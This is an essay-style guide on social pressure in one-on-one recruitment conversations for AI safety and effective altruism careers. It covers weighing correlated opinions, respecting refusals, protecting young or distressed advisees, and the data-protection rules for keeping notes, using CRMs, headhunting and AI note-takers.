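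Accounts from 2026 are more mixed. A Carnegie Mellon student wrote *Are we cooked?* after a three-day workshop that the MIT and Harvard AI safety groups held that March. The student had always wanted an academic career and had never expected much pushback. At the workshop, people argued that AI might automate research within a few years and questioned how much impact an academic would have. On the second day the student talked and thought from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. the next day, then fell ill. The student felt "alone" for a couple of days afterward and learned that other people who go to such workshops feel this too. Yet the student called the criticism fair, valued the event and still planned to go to graduate school. This is one person's account, much of it written on the way home, and only some of the arguments happened in one-on-ones.

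*Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), a feature in the University of Pennsylvania student magazine *34th Street*, includes interviews with two people who had tried to interest others in effective altruism or AI safety. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the University of Toronto's EA club, received grant money from CEA and had mentors she found "proselytize-y". She liked the ideas but quit because she felt "instrumental". Samuel Ratnam attended Non-Trivial, a programme for high-school students, and thought its worksheets felt like indoctrination. He later returned as a facilitator, tried to "AI safety-pill" others, and now does alignment research. Neither describes a particular one-on-one, and a journalist chose the quotations. Lin's case suggests that organisers can feel pressure themselves as well as put it on students.

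### How a friendly conversation can press someone

Most of the advisers in these stories were friendly, and friendliness is part of the pressure. An organiser buys the coffee, lends a book and spends an hour on a stranger's problems. The stranger would like to give something back, and agreeing is the easiest way to do it. In its guidance page *One-on-ones*, CEA suggests offering food or drink because this makes people readier to commit to talking. This is ordinary hospitality, and few people will change career because of it. Free flights and a paid weekend away are harder to disregard, and the Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme that introduced teenagers to EA-related ideas, also offered scholarships of up to $50,000.

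People also like to please whoever is in front of them. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* (2023) describes how newcomers to AI safety reading groups can sense which arguments they are supposed to find correct and go along with the facilitator. They may leave believing a conclusion while still confused about the reasoning. In a one-on-one, nobody else is present to object on the newcomer's behalf, as a braver member of a reading group might.

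A twenty-year-old student organiser may not feel like an authority, but a first-year who has just heard of the field may see them as an expert. Hawking advises organisers to assume that people find them more important and harder to criticise than they think. Inviting criticism is not enough, because newcomers watch how organisers respond to it. One of Hawking's friends raised objections in the first session of an introductory course. The organisers thanked him but gave no satisfying answer, then built on the claims he had disputed.

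Advisers who can offer introductions or grants give people a material reason to agree. Hawking points out that friendship and respect can be reasons to agree too. If people get them only by calling AI safety a big deal, some will say so for the company. This also hurts the adviser, who can't easily tell sincere agreement from polite agreement. Dave noticed that nobody asked him to defend his belief in AI safety, but he had to explain himself once he started to doubt it. He would like experienced members to ask newcomers who agree with them why they agree.

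Urgency adds to the pressure. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* advises group leaders that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline", because AI systems may soon do the safety research themselves. Organisers who believe this have a reason to hurry, and advisees can adopt their urgency without examining the forecast. In *Arguments for and against me dropping out* (2026), a student organiser who has finished one year of university describes often feeling a need to act quickly because little time is left, and admits that this belief in short timelines is "pretty unprincipled". Nobody in the post tells the student to leave, so people can feel this pressure even when no recruiter is urging them.

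### When five opinions count as one

If one person's opinion should move you a little, should five people's move you a lot? Dave's experience at the retreat raises this question, and a statistics student like Sam could work out that the answer depends on where the five people got their opinions.

Suppose Sam goes to a conference thinking there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that AI safety is the world's most pressing problem. Suppose also that a given person is twice as likely to tell Sam so if it is true as if it is false. Each person who reached the view independently then doubles the odds, so hearing it from five such people would raise them to 32 to 4, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%.

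Now suppose all five heard the same podcast and repeat its conclusion. The first person doubles Sam's odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. The other four show only that the podcast is popular, so Sam should stay at 33%. The conversations could feel the same in both cases.

| Independent sources behind the five opinions | Odds | Sam's justified belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 to 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 to 4 | 67% |
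| 4 | 16 to 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 32 to 4 | 89% |

People's opinions are rarely exact copies of one another. Someone who first met the idea in a podcast and then spent two years testing AI models has added some evidence of their own. If the first opinion doubles Sam's odds and each of the other four raises them by a fifth, Sam ends up at about 51%. If Sam treated thirty opinions as fully independent, the odds would come to about 268 million to 1. Nobody should be that sure of anything after a weekend of conversations, so the assumption of independence must be wrong.

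Sam also needs to consider who was invited. At a retreat for people who already think AI is the top priority, Sam would hear that view whether or not it is true, so even the first person's opinion is almost no evidence for it. The arguments may still be good, but Sam should weigh each one once, however many people repeat it.

In AI safety the sources do overlap. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which a small circle of donors with ties to EA funds many of the non-profits and training programmes. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, and it is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, friends and partners, and Transformer warns that in such a bubble "groupthink may be mistaken for truth".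 The overlap is far from complete, since people in the field argue fiercely about which research is worth doing. They agree much more that advanced AI is dangerous, and newcomers hear that opinion most often.

The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. According to the AI professor David Krueger, most academics dismissed this kind of research as "very fringe" until quite recently. Suppose five lecturers tell Sam that AI risk is nonsense, and each independent opinion halves the odds. Sam's belief falls to 0.8% if the lecturers formed their opinions independently, but only to 11% if they all picked up the same opinion from their department.

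Sam can't measure independence exactly, but can ask each person where their view came from and which part they have checked. Keeping a record also helps. For example, Madeleine L wrote up the advice from the Oxford conference, named the source of most points, and treated the advice as possibilities to test rather than facts.

### What the defenders get right

People who hold these conversations can reasonably reply that the evidence of pressure is anecdotal and that much of it comes from people who left unhappy. A community builder in Cambridge, commenting on Hawking's post, recalled overhearing about ten groups of three students at a freshers' fair describe EA as a cult. Those students were only 1–2% of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed. Another commenter did not want to give up useful practices over "a few sarcastic teenagers", and would rather hear from capable people who shared some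 of EA's goals, had thought hard about joining and decided not to.

This is a good answer to the claim that most one-on-ones are manipulative. But it doesn't show that pressure is rare, because organisers seldom ask the people who walked away. Hawking adds that asking may not help much, since people who have left owe the group nothing and may give whatever vague answer ends the conversation soonest. Hawking suggests offering pizza to people who drop out of introductory courses in exchange for feedback. They would probably answer more frankly if someone from outside the group made the offer.

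Most advisees say they are satisfied, so the typical call probably isn't unpleasant. But people can enjoy a conversation that pressures them. Dave felt welcome and inspired at his conference, and would probably have given it a high score that week.

Some discomfort is also unavoidable. An adviser who never says anything unwelcome can't help someone with a bad plan, and the Carnegie Mellon student was right to take the question about academic careers seriously. Advisees can distinguish this discomfort from pressure by imagining the same point in a letter from a stranger. "Will you have enough influence as a professor if AI automates research by 2030?" would be just as uncomfortable to read, but the advisee would no longer be afraid of disappointing the adviser.

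Finally, a recruiter may put more pressure on an advisee because they sincerely believe the advisee could help prevent a catastrophe. Someone who had also felt social pressure to believe that AI risk is high replied to Dave that, to a person who thinks the end of the world is near, someone who disagrees is "at best useless and at worst harmful". An adviser who thinks this way will find it hard to accept "no" as a reasonable answer. The person who replied to Dave also noted that many leading researchers are much less certain than the general mood suggests, and newcomers would benefit from hearing that early.

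### Signs that an adviser or observer can notice

Advisers can't see what an advisee is thinking, but they can notice what the two of them are doing.

| Sign | What the adviser can do |
|---|---|
| The advisee agrees with everything | Ask which part they find least convincing, then wait |
| The advisee repeats a conclusion but can't explain it | Ask for the best argument on each side, in their own words |
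| The adviser thanks the advisee for an objection and moves on | Answer it, or admit having no answer and write it down |
| The adviser asks for reasons only when the advisee disagrees | Ask for reasons after agreement too |
| The advisee gives a new reason for refusing each time the adviser answers the last one | Stop answering, because the person has probably decided and is being polite |
| The meeting runs past the time they agreed | End it, and let the advisee choose whether to meet again |

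Several of these remedies resemble those in *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, which also recommends that organisers stop trying to persuade people in conversation and focus on helping those who are already motivated. Organisers can still disagree with bad ideas under this approach. An adviser who explains why they think an idea is wrong treats the advisee as someone who can argue back.

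The test of understanding should apply to advisers too. In a reply to *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's work with university groups, wrote that roughly the most common reason for turning down a group's request for support was that its organisers agreed with EA ideas without understanding the main arguments around them. Staff test for this by raising counterarguments in interviews with applicants. An organiser who has never heard a good objection to AI safety may try to dismiss the first one they hear instead of considering it.

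A colleague who sits in with the advisee's permission can note who does most of the talking and how the adviser responds when the advisee first says "I'm not sure". For practices that a whole group uses, Hawking suggests asking a few friends outside EA what they think, and dropping anything that many people would find creepy if they knew about it.

### Accepting a refusal

McCurdy tells new university organisers that some people will disagree with EA ideas, "and that is okay". Many organisers would agree in principle but still treat a particular person's refusal as a misunderstanding.

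*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* is an organiser's account of a group at the University of British Columbia. The organiser believed that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of causing extinction within a decade, and couldn't understand why members did not feel the same urgency. The possible explanations turned out to be mostly practical problems that another talk about extinction would not have solved. Paid jobs in the field looked out of reach, the university had no interested faculty, the region had no major AI safety organisation, and some students had money worries.

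It is easy to accidentally reopen a decision someone has made. In a comment on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, someone thanked a person who hadn't made it as an AI safety researcher, then wrote "You shouldn't feel any pressure, but have you considered" and listed training newcomers, giving feedback and doing outreach. The person may have welcomed the ideas, having given up only on research. But telling someone not to feel pressure doesn't remove it. The commenter could have asked, "Would you like to hear about other ways to help, or would you rather leave it there?"

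An adviser may have good reason not to give up at the first "no". Another commenter on the same post had read 80,000 Hours in 2017, felt obviously unqualified for AI safety research, and was glad to have ignored that feeling. An adviser who suspects that someone is underrating themselves can say so once, with the evidence, and then drop it. For people who prefer another cause, CEA's advice to organisers about donors works just as well for careers. It recommends helping a donor who has already chosen a cause to give well within it, because one conversation is unlikely to change their mind and pushing may waste the chance to be useful.

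If Sam writes to say that the malaria team has offered a job, and that AI safety is off the table, Ana could reply:

> Congratulations! I'm glad they want you back. I won't bring up AI safety again unless you do. If you'd still like to meet either of the PhD students, I'm happy to introduce you, and you're welcome at our events whatever you're working on.

When Sam refuses, Ana doesn't ask for reasons or add a last argument. She keeps the invitation's promise that introductions wouldn't depend on Sam agreeing, so Sam loses nothing by refusing.

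### Leaving time before a decision

Dave complained mainly that retreats left him no time to check anything. For five days people made confident claims on subjects he knew little about, and he could have read the counterarguments only by sitting alone in his room. McCurdy replied that retreats give people a rare chance to step back from daily life and think about big decisions, and rejected the idea that they work mainly by switching off people's defences. But McCurdy also strongly favours people having other communities to go back to. Dave and McCurdy can both be right if people use retreats to think about big decisions but wait until they are home to make them.

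Advisers should never ask for a decision about a degree, a job or a move during the conversation. Waiting overnight is enough before joining a reading group. Before resigning or leaving university, a month's wait is a sensible minimum, and the advisee should use some of that time for a long talk with someone who has no connection to AI safety. If applications for a fellowship close sooner, the advisee can apply and decide later whether to accept an offer. Advisers should also say who set a deadline, because "applications close on Friday" and "I'd love to know by Friday" are easy to confuse.

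Other advisees could copy the Carnegie Mellon student, who wrote down their views on the flight to the workshop and compared them with their views on the way back. Adding a third entry a month later would be even better. An advisee who went from 20% to 80% over a weekend and back to 30% by the following month has learned how much the people around them influenced the change.

The student who was thinking of dropping out allowed several months for the decision, putting it off until the end of the semester. In the post, the student sets out arguments on both sides and asks strangers for feedback. The student also stopped treating the choice as all or nothing, since taking a single class is an option too. One commenter proposed switching to an easier degree, which would free up time and still provide a qualification in case AI progress is slower than expected. An adviser who hears "I'm thinking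 of dropping out" can help most by looking for reversible options like these.

### Distressed and very young advisees

34th Street Magazine also describes a woman it calls Alice, who took part in the Atlas Fellowship as a teenager. On the last night, while the other students sang karaoke, an instructor took her into another room because he worried her feminism came from an echo chamber. He argued that biological differences might explain why men do better in logical pursuits. He had set a timer and told her she could rejoin the party when it went off, so there was "no pressure to stay". When it rang, Alice was crying, and she stayed to argue.

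The subject was sexism, not AI or careers, and the magazine gives only Alice's side. But the setting had most of the features an adviser should avoid. The instructor was in charge, Alice had not asked for the conversation, and they were away from everyone else at night. She knew from the timer when she could leave, but that is different from being free to leave at any moment. CEA advises meeting in a public place, asking at the start how much time each person has, and not running over. Advisers should also say that either person can end the meeting early without giving a reason.

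When an advisee becomes distressed, the adviser should stop arguing, even if the argument is nearly finished. The adviser can ask whether the person would like to take a break, have some company or go home, and should not raise careers again that day. The next morning, the adviser should send a message asking how the person is, without a reading list. If someone talks about harming themselves, the adviser should stay with them and get help from emergency services or a crisis line. CEA's collection of resources for group organisers includes a page on mental health crises, which advisers should read before they need it.

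Believing that AI is dangerous can also cause distress. Hazem Hassan, who runs the University of Pennsylvania's EA club, compared it in the same article to thinking that the whole world has cancer while nobody around you agrees. Hassan said that AI risk had made the far future less exciting to think about, though this didn't make the ideas wrong. An adviser who shares the fear may understand it well, but may also reinforce it without meaning to. The advisee needs at least one person to talk to who doesn't work on the subject. Advisers should be especially careful not to offer a job in AI safety as the cure for fear of AI, because turning down the job would then feel like choosing to be afraid.

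Teenagers need more protection than adults. Atlas took students aged 13 to 19, and a 15-year-old has had little chance to form the settled views that help an adult resist a confident stranger. An adviser meeting anyone under 18 should follow the safeguarding rules of the school or programme, make sure a parent or guardian knows about the meeting, and hold it where other adults can see. The adviser should talk about subjects to study and things to try, and should never suggest leaving school, moving city or keeping the conversation secret. The Centre for Effective Altruism advises people who run programmes for high-school students on managing such risks, and organisers should ask for this advice before the programme starts.

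### Where complaints can go

Someone who feels pressured can start by telling the adviser, if that feels safe. Many advisers won't have noticed that they were applying pressure and will be embarrassed. People who would rather not tell the adviser need somebody else to go to, and groups should name that person in advance.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has a community health team that advises people who have run into conflict or unfair treatment in EA. CEA's *Resources for group organizers on supporting a good culture* encourages anyone unsure about seeking support to talk to the team, a friend or someone else they trust. It also points organisers to guidance on codes of conduct and on appointing a community contact person, whom members can approach about problems. CEA's *Community health resources for EA groups* (2025) is meant for "EA-aligned" groups as well as EA ones, which should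 cover many AI safety groups.

The team has experience of the movement, but it is part of CEA, which also funds and trains group organisers. Someone who hopes for a grant, or whose complaint is about CEA's own mentors, may prefer to complain elsewhere. A student can go to the students' union or the university's complaints office. A client of an advising organisation can write to the adviser's manager, and a client of a certified career counsellor can also complain to the body that certified the counsellor. Harassment or assault is a matter for the university or the police, whatever else the group does about it.

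Before naming anyone in a complaint, a person can ask who will see it and whether any of those people decide on grants or jobs. A small group can choose a contact person who doesn't hold one-on-ones and has no say over money. If the group is three friends who do everything together, the contact should come from outside it.

### Questions an advisee can ask

An advisee who feels rushed or unsure can slow things down with a question. These work in the conversation or in a message afterwards:

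- **"What would you suggest if I had already ruled out AI safety?"** A good adviser will have some ideas, or will know someone who does.
- **"Where did your view come from, and which part have you checked yourself?"** This helps the advisee to avoid counting one source several times.
- **"Who has thought about this carefully and would tell me not to do it?"** An adviser who can't name anyone may not know the objections well.
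- **"When did you last advise someone to stay where they were?"** An adviser who struggles to think of a case may be giving everyone the same advice.
- **"What happens if I take a month to decide?"** Sometimes the advisee would miss a real deadline, but often nothing happens.

An advisee can end the conversation by saying "I'd like to stop here, thanks." They don't need to ask a clever question or explain why they are leaving, even if the adviser bought the coffee.

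## Notes, shared records and follow-up

After a one-on-one, the adviser usually has follow-up to do, such as sending an article or asking a researcher whether they would talk to the advisee. Many advisers also write down who the advisee is and what they discussed. If they put these notes in a shared spreadsheet or a contact-management system (CRM), software that sales teams use to keep track of customers, the notes become a contact record that colleagues can read. The advisee may not know that this record exists.

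### What advisers record and why

A useful record can be very short. One commenter on Thomas's guide writes down action points during the conversation, such as people to introduce, and recommends a paper notebook because some people find typing on a phone rude. The other person can also see a notebook on the table and ask about it.

Organisers need to record much more when they use their notes to compare people, for example to choose whom to invite when time is short or to find candidates for committee roles, which Thomas counts among the aims of one-on-ones. They then start recording opinions as well as facts.

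| Use | What the adviser needs | Who is likely to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending something to read | An email address and a topic | The adviser |
| Making an introduction | A few lines on the advisee's background and question | The adviser and the new contact |
| Reminding the advisee of a plan | The plan and a date | The adviser |
| Choosing whom to spend time on | Attendance, interests and organisers' opinions | The committee and its successors |
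| Suggesting candidates to employers | Work history, availability and an assessment | Headhunters and hiring managers |

Opinions in shared notes cause more trouble than facts because they stay on file after the impression behind them has faded. Student committees change almost every year, so a new organiser may read that a student they have never met is "not very committed", in a note by someone who has since graduated. The student may have had exams that month, but they can't correct the remark because they have never seen it.

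### How EA Oxford followed up

EA Oxford's organisers followed up with members by writing to them about three times a year, or up to six times for the keenest. They used attendance and knowledge of EA to judge who counted as a current member, so somebody had to remember or record both.

The group kept some of its information in HubSpot, a commercial CRM. Thomas, in a 2018 guide, tells organisers to check it before a first meeting to see whether the person has borrowed a book, so they can ask what the person thought of it. After the meeting, the organiser sent some reading. Newcomers got a fairly standard selection, perhaps with one article on something they had mentioned. For people further along, the organiser chose articles to suit their degree, career plans or interests. Organisers who were short of ideas for newcomers could ask colleagues on the group's Slack channel. Thomas also wanted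 organisers to help people keep their own resolutions, for example by offering to meet in a few weeks to discuss a thesis the person thought they ought to read.

Organisers usually waited a couple of months before using a book loan as a reason to write again. Thomas worried about how offering a book might look, and told organisers to do it in a way that didn't remind people of religious cults.

Anyone who borrows a book expects the lender to record the loan and perhaps ask for the book back. They would be less likely to guess that an organiser would look up the loan before meeting them for coffee, or that the group lent books partly to arrange another conversation. A student who heard from the group six times a year couldn't tell that others heard half as often, or that the difference depended on attendance. Thomas doesn't describe what the group told members about HubSpot, so they may have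 known more than the guide suggests.

None of this is sinister, and most students probably wouldn't mind if they found out. But the organiser could easily have told them when handing over the book: "We keep a list of who has borrowed what, and I'll write in January to ask what you thought of it."

### The dispute over tracking students

In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, Hawking objected to groups tracking students in CRMs. Hawking especially disliked organisers recording details of conversations without asking, and was struck that they seemed surprised when anyone minded. Some readers agreed that this sounded like an invasion of privacy.

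Others thought the organisers were doing what any competent society does. One pointed out that fraternities and sororities note who comes to which recruitment event, and that student publications track who has written enough articles to join the staff. Leaders also discuss individuals out of kindness, such as when someone spent most of the last event alone. A former sorority recruiter was sure that community builders should have CRMs, and said her sorority had called its own a "Potential New Member Sheet".

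Another commenter first thought a CRM was basic good practice, then realised that their own student group had apparently never had one and that they would have found it a bit creepy. They decided that a circle of friends with a shared hobby needs records less than a religious, political or environmental group does. In the end they leaned towards keeping records even for an orchestra or science club, because student groups change leaders so often that they struggle to survive without records.

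These comparisons justify less than they seem to, because sorority recruits know that members are assessing them, and student journalists generally know how many articles they have to write. A student who accepts an invitation to coffee has had no such warning. Continuity is a good reason to give next year's president a list of members and speakers, but it doesn't justify passing on what a student said about their parents.

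The most practical reply came from someone whose group often discusses sensitive subjects. Its organisers tell the person that they would like to introduce them to others with something in common, then ask whether they may take notes to share with those people. The person learns what the notes are for and who will read them, much as in Messinger's script for asking permission. However, agreeing to notes for introductions doesn't cover every later use, so someone should ask again if the committee wants to use the notes to choose who gets a free place at a retreat.

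### Attendance lists and private remarks

An attendance list records something that everyone in the room could see, and Sam can point out a mistake in it. But if Ana writes, "Sam is worried about disappointing their parents," she is recording something Sam told only her, perhaps half joking. Sam can't know whether she wrote it down or understood it correctly. The note is also about Sam's parents, who have never heard of Ana.

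An attendance list can still become more sensitive depending on how a group uses it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives a similar example in *What is special category data?*. "Special category" data gets extra legal protection and includes data on health and on religious or philosophical beliefs. If someone posts on social media that they are at a place of worship, the post alone is unlikely to qualify. But if the platform infers the person's religion from the post, or shows them different adverts as a result, it is handling special category data, whether or not its inference is right.

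By the same reasoning, a list of people who came to a talk on future generations does not in itself record their philosophical beliefs. But the committee may be recording those beliefs if it uses the list to guess who accepts longtermism and treats those people differently.

### What the law requires in the UK and EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Both cover information about identifiable living people. They exempt purely personal activities, such as keeping a diary or a list of friends' birthdays, but notes an organiser keeps for a group are unlikely to be exempt.

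The closest court case is *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether data-protection law applied to notes that some Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took after calling on strangers. The notes included names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances, and helped the Witnesses remember the conversation if they called again. The people they visited neither knew about the notes nor agreed to them. The Jehovah's Witnesses community argued that the notes were informal and personal, and that it never saw them.

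The court decided that the law applied. As the court explained in its press release, *A religious community, such as the Jehovah's Witnesses, is a controller* (2018), preaching to strangers goes beyond a person's private life. Handwritten notes are covered if their structure makes it easy to find a person again. The community shared responsibility for the notes, even if it had no access to them, because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching.

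The community then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that having to get consent interfered with its religious freedom. The judges rejected the complaint in *Case of Jehovah's Witnesses v. Finland* (2023). They couldn't see how asking for consent would stop anyone practising their religion, and the community had offered no evidence that doing so discouraged preaching. It also didn't matter that some of the names and addresses were already public.

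Like the preachers, advisers make notes about a stranger's beliefs so they can continue a persuasive conversation later. The 2018 ruling interpreted an older directive, but the GDPR kept that directive's main definitions. An organisation that coordinates student one-on-ones could therefore share responsibility for notes it never reads, depending on how much it influences why and how the students take them. A group that uses a spreadsheet or CRM can't rely on the argument about informal handwritten notes, because the law covers computer records however they are arranged.

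### What a small student group has to do

Small groups must also follow data protection law, though they can skip much of the paperwork. Who is responsible for compliance varies between universities. At Cambridge, each society is responsible for its own, according to the university's *Student clubs and societies*. At York, the students' union tells groups in *Data protection* that it is legally responsible for them. Organisers should therefore first ask their own union who is responsible.

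The Cambridge guidance would require an AI safety group to do roughly the following:

- Choose a lawful basis for keeping the data. For most societies this is either consent, which people have to give actively, or "legitimate interests", which means that the group has a good reason that the person's own interests don't outweigh.
- Give people a privacy notice when they join, explaining what the group will do with their information, and tell them if that changes.
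- Collect only what the group needs, keep it accurate and secure, and delete it when it is no longer useful.
- Let people see the information about them, including emails that discuss them. They can also ask the group to correct or delete it, although the group doesn't have to agree to every request.
- Share contact details outside the group only if the privacy notice clearly says so.

Cambridge advises societies to get consent before sending anything that might count as marketing, which includes messages to individuals that promote the society's aims. An email inviting someone to discuss careers in AI safety could easily count. Sam ticked a box asking for a chat, so Ana has a much better reason to email than an organiser who copied Sam's address from another society's list.

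The ICO's *Special category data* requires a separate condition, in addition to a lawful basis, for recording information about health or beliefs. For a student group, the most obvious condition is explicit consent. Another condition, for not-for-profit bodies, covers only members, former members and people in regular contact, so it probably wouldn't cover notes from a first coffee with a stranger. It is debatable whether an opinion about AI risk counts as a "philosophical belief". A view on the moral status of animals or future people is more likely to count, and "seems depressed" is clearly about health. The easiest solution is usually not to write these things down.

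Most student societies don't have to pay the ICO's annual data-protection fee. In *Paying a data protection fee*, the ICO limits the exemption to not-for-profit bodies that hold only the data they need for membership, support and activities. A group that trades and shares personal data loses the exemption, so organisers who plan to pass profiles to recruiters should first check whether they still qualify. Exempt groups must still follow the rest of data-protection law. Parliament amended the UK rules in 2025 and the changes are now in force, so organisers should check the date on any guide they find.

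Groups outside the UK and EU may have different legal duties. A US society that advises only US students generally falls outside both the UK and EU GDPR, but its members may dislike secret notes just as much.

### What 80,000 Hours does with advising data

80,000 Hours holds far more information than a student group and explains its use in more detail. According to its *Website Privacy Notice*, last updated in May 2026, it may collect an advisee's career history, plans, salary and reflections on themselves as a candidate. It may also record beliefs related to its focus areas, and mental health details that people mention in surveys or conversations. It lists both as sensitive information and generally asks for explicit consent to use them, but reserves the right to rely on other legal grounds.

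Partner organisations may give 80,000 Hours details of their job applicants, employees or volunteers, which it can use to decide whom to offer its services. It also consults public sources such as LinkedIn. Someone could therefore be in its records before contacting it.

Advisees may want to know about several less obvious points before a call:

- They can email to ask that some or all of their information stay between them and the adviser. 80,000 Hours tries to accommodate reasonable requests, with exceptions such as safeguarding.
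- If a friend referred them, 80,000 Hours may tell that friend whether the application succeeded. Applicants can opt out on the form.
- Employers sometimes report back on the people 80,000 Hours suggests, including whether they got an interview or the job. They usually report totals, but occasionally give names.
- There is no fixed date for deletion. 80,000 Hours keeps information for as long as it needs it for its purposes, and the period depends on its dealings with the person.

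The confidentiality option is valuable, but advisees have to know about it to use it. Someone who wants to talk about burnout, or about doubts that might put off an employer, should send the email before the call. 80,000 Hours could make this easier by offering the option on the booking form.

### From an advising call to an employer's shortlist

80,000 Hours also uses the records to find candidates for employers. It stopped its headhunting service in January 2021 and restarted it in 2023, partly because it had learned about many more people's careers. It reports sending employers 1,416 names from 98 searches in 2023 and 3,960 names from 129 searches in 2024. The average list grew from about 14 names to 31, though the same person can appear on several lists.

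Staff used to spend two to five hours on each search. Since April 2025, hiring managers have been able to fill in a form instead. A large language model then draws up a list, and a person checks it. This can take as little as five minutes of staff time. The service carried out 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, more than double its previous record. 80,000 Hours said at the time that it wasn't sure how the automated lists compared with those its staff had made.

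An advisee can gain a lot from this. In the first part of 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of 15 people who had taken roles that would probably have stayed empty without a search. These people hadn't applied, and the employers weren't otherwise considering them. Someone like Jo, who could spend forty hours on applications, would be very glad to get an unexpected email from an employer.

Sharing records has a drawback, because people speak differently to an adviser than to a recruiter. Someone might tell an adviser about a fear of public speaking, or about wanting to leave after a year. 80,000 Hours promises that it will share details with outside organisations only with the person's explicit consent, will avoid passing on sensitive or unnecessary information, and will never take payment for sharing. It may also contact the person and suggest that they apply, which leaves the decision to them.

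Consent is most meaningful when the person knows what information each employer will receive. An advisee who ticks a box in March may have forgotten it by October, when their circumstances have changed and their current boss might hear about the referral. Before sending a name, the headhunter could write: "May I suggest you to this organisation for this job? Here is what I'd tell them." This would slow down a service built for speed, but it would catch mistakes and save employers from contacting people who have just started another job.

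### AI tools and note-takers

Besides sorting applications, 80,000 Hours uses AI to choose people to approach, draft follow-up emails and transcribe calls. Its headhunting service also uses AI to help write notes on individual candidates for hiring managers. The organisation tests whether its tools' output matches that of trained staff, makes random checks, and takes steps to ensure that nobody trains an LLM on personal information from its records.

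80,000 Hours offers a human review of applications but not of the notes on candidates. A mistake in the notes could do more harm, since a hiring manager who reads that someone "lacks management experience" may move on to the next name. Candidates can still use their general legal rights to ask for a copy of the notes and correct any errors.

A transcript includes much that a note-taker would leave out, such as the joke about a former boss, the partner's visa problem and the long pause before an answer. The advisee can also use it to reread the advice and check what the adviser actually said about their chances.

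Developers of AI meeting tools have proposed some sensible rules. *Jarvis* (2026) describes an AI agent that joins video meetings under its own name in the participant list, so that it is never a hidden listener. The paper follows the custom for AI note-takers, which announce themselves, and treats joining the meeting after the announcement as consent. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025), a survey of AI systems that listen to conversations, recommends informing everyone about recording, removing personal details where possible and encrypting what is stored. For systems that remember people between conversations, *PERSIST* (2026) adds that users should be able to inspect and delete those memories.

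Treating attendance as consent to an AI note-taker is wrong for a career call, though it may be fine for colleagues discussing a research paper. An advisee who objects would have to give up the advice, and may also fear annoying someone who could introduce them to employers. The adviser should ask a day or two before the call and make refusing easy: "I'd like to use an AI note-taker so I can concentrate on talking to you. I'll send you the transcript and delete my copy after a month. If you'd rather I didn't use it, I'll take a few notes by hand." If the advisee agrees, the adviser should still offer to switch the note-taker off when the conversation turns to health, family or a current employer.

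### Rewriting a contact record

Suppose that Ana goes back to her room after the coffee with Sam and types this into the group's shared spreadsheet:

> Sam, 2nd-year stats. Really sharp, maybe top 5% of people we've met. Still stuck on malaria and a bit defensive about it. Seems anxious, which is probably why they want the safe option. Half accepts longtermism. Get them to the spring retreat before the malaria team offers a job. Still has our copy of *Superintelligence*, so use that as an excuse to message.

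Sam would be hurt to read this, despite the compliment. Ana has guessed at Sam's mental health and used the guess to explain away a reasonable preference, and she has recorded a philosophical belief without asking. The plan for the retreat is worse, because it depends on Sam not knowing why the invitation came when it did.

Ana could write this instead:

> Sam is a second-year statistics student who met Ana on 12 February. Sam asked whether a master's in epidemiology would make it harder to work on AI later, and asked for an example of a statistician who has made a difference in AI safety. Sam enjoyed modelling malaria last summer and plans to talk to that team again. Ana will put both questions to one of the PhD students by 19 February. Sam has agreed that the committee can read this note, which must be deleted by 30 June.

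The new version records what Sam asked for and did, leaves out what Ana thinks Sam is like, and has a date for deletion. It is kinder than the first version and also more useful, because another organiser could take over from Ana and know exactly what the group had promised. From the first version, they would mainly learn how to manage Sam.

Ana can check the note by sending it to Sam that evening and asking whether anything is wrong or should come out. The note then also serves as a follow-up message, and Ana has no secret version to explain later. An advisee who isn't sent a note can ask, "Do you keep notes on these conversations, who can read them, and could I have a copy?"

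Organisers wouldn't solve much by keeping the record polite and moving their frank opinions to a private chat, because Sam's right to see information about Sam can extend to those messages too. Groups sometimes need to record something unwelcome, such as a complaint that a member harassed someone. That belongs in a separate file that only the people handling the complaint can open, and the group should ask the university or students' union for help.

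When Sam takes the malaria job and rules out AI safety, Ana should delete the note and keep only Sam's name, contact details and the instruction "don't contact about AI safety careers". The Finnish congregations kept a similar list of people who didn't want visits, and pointed out that they couldn't respect such a request without recording who had made it. Such a list needs protection like any other record, and nobody should use it to plan another attempt to recruit the people on it.

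### A follow-up schedule that ends

A student who heard from EA Oxford once a term would get nine invitations over a three-year degree, or 18 on the busier schedule. Someone who always says yes may welcome them, but a group needs a rule for when to stop inviting someone who never answers, because each message seems harmless to the organiser who sends it.

This schedule allows at most two messages to someone who doesn't reply:

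| When | What the adviser does | If there is no reply |
|---|---|---|
| Within two days | Sends the promised links and a copy of the note, and offers any introductions | Introduces the advisee to nobody |
| Two weeks later, only if the advisee agreed to a reminder | Asks about the step the advisee chose, and says that this is the last message unless they reply | Stops writing |
| On the deletion date | Deletes the note and sends nothing | Keeps only a request not to be contacted, if there was one |

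If the advisee replies, the two can agree on a date for the next message or that there won't be one. Before introducing the advisee to someone, the adviser should ask both people and let the advisee see how they will be described. Advisees often write a better description themselves.

A borrower needs only one message about the book, on a date they knew about. If the group doesn't mind losing the book, Ana can write, "Keep it if you're still reading, or pass it on to a friend." Sam then doesn't have to come for another coffee to return the favour.

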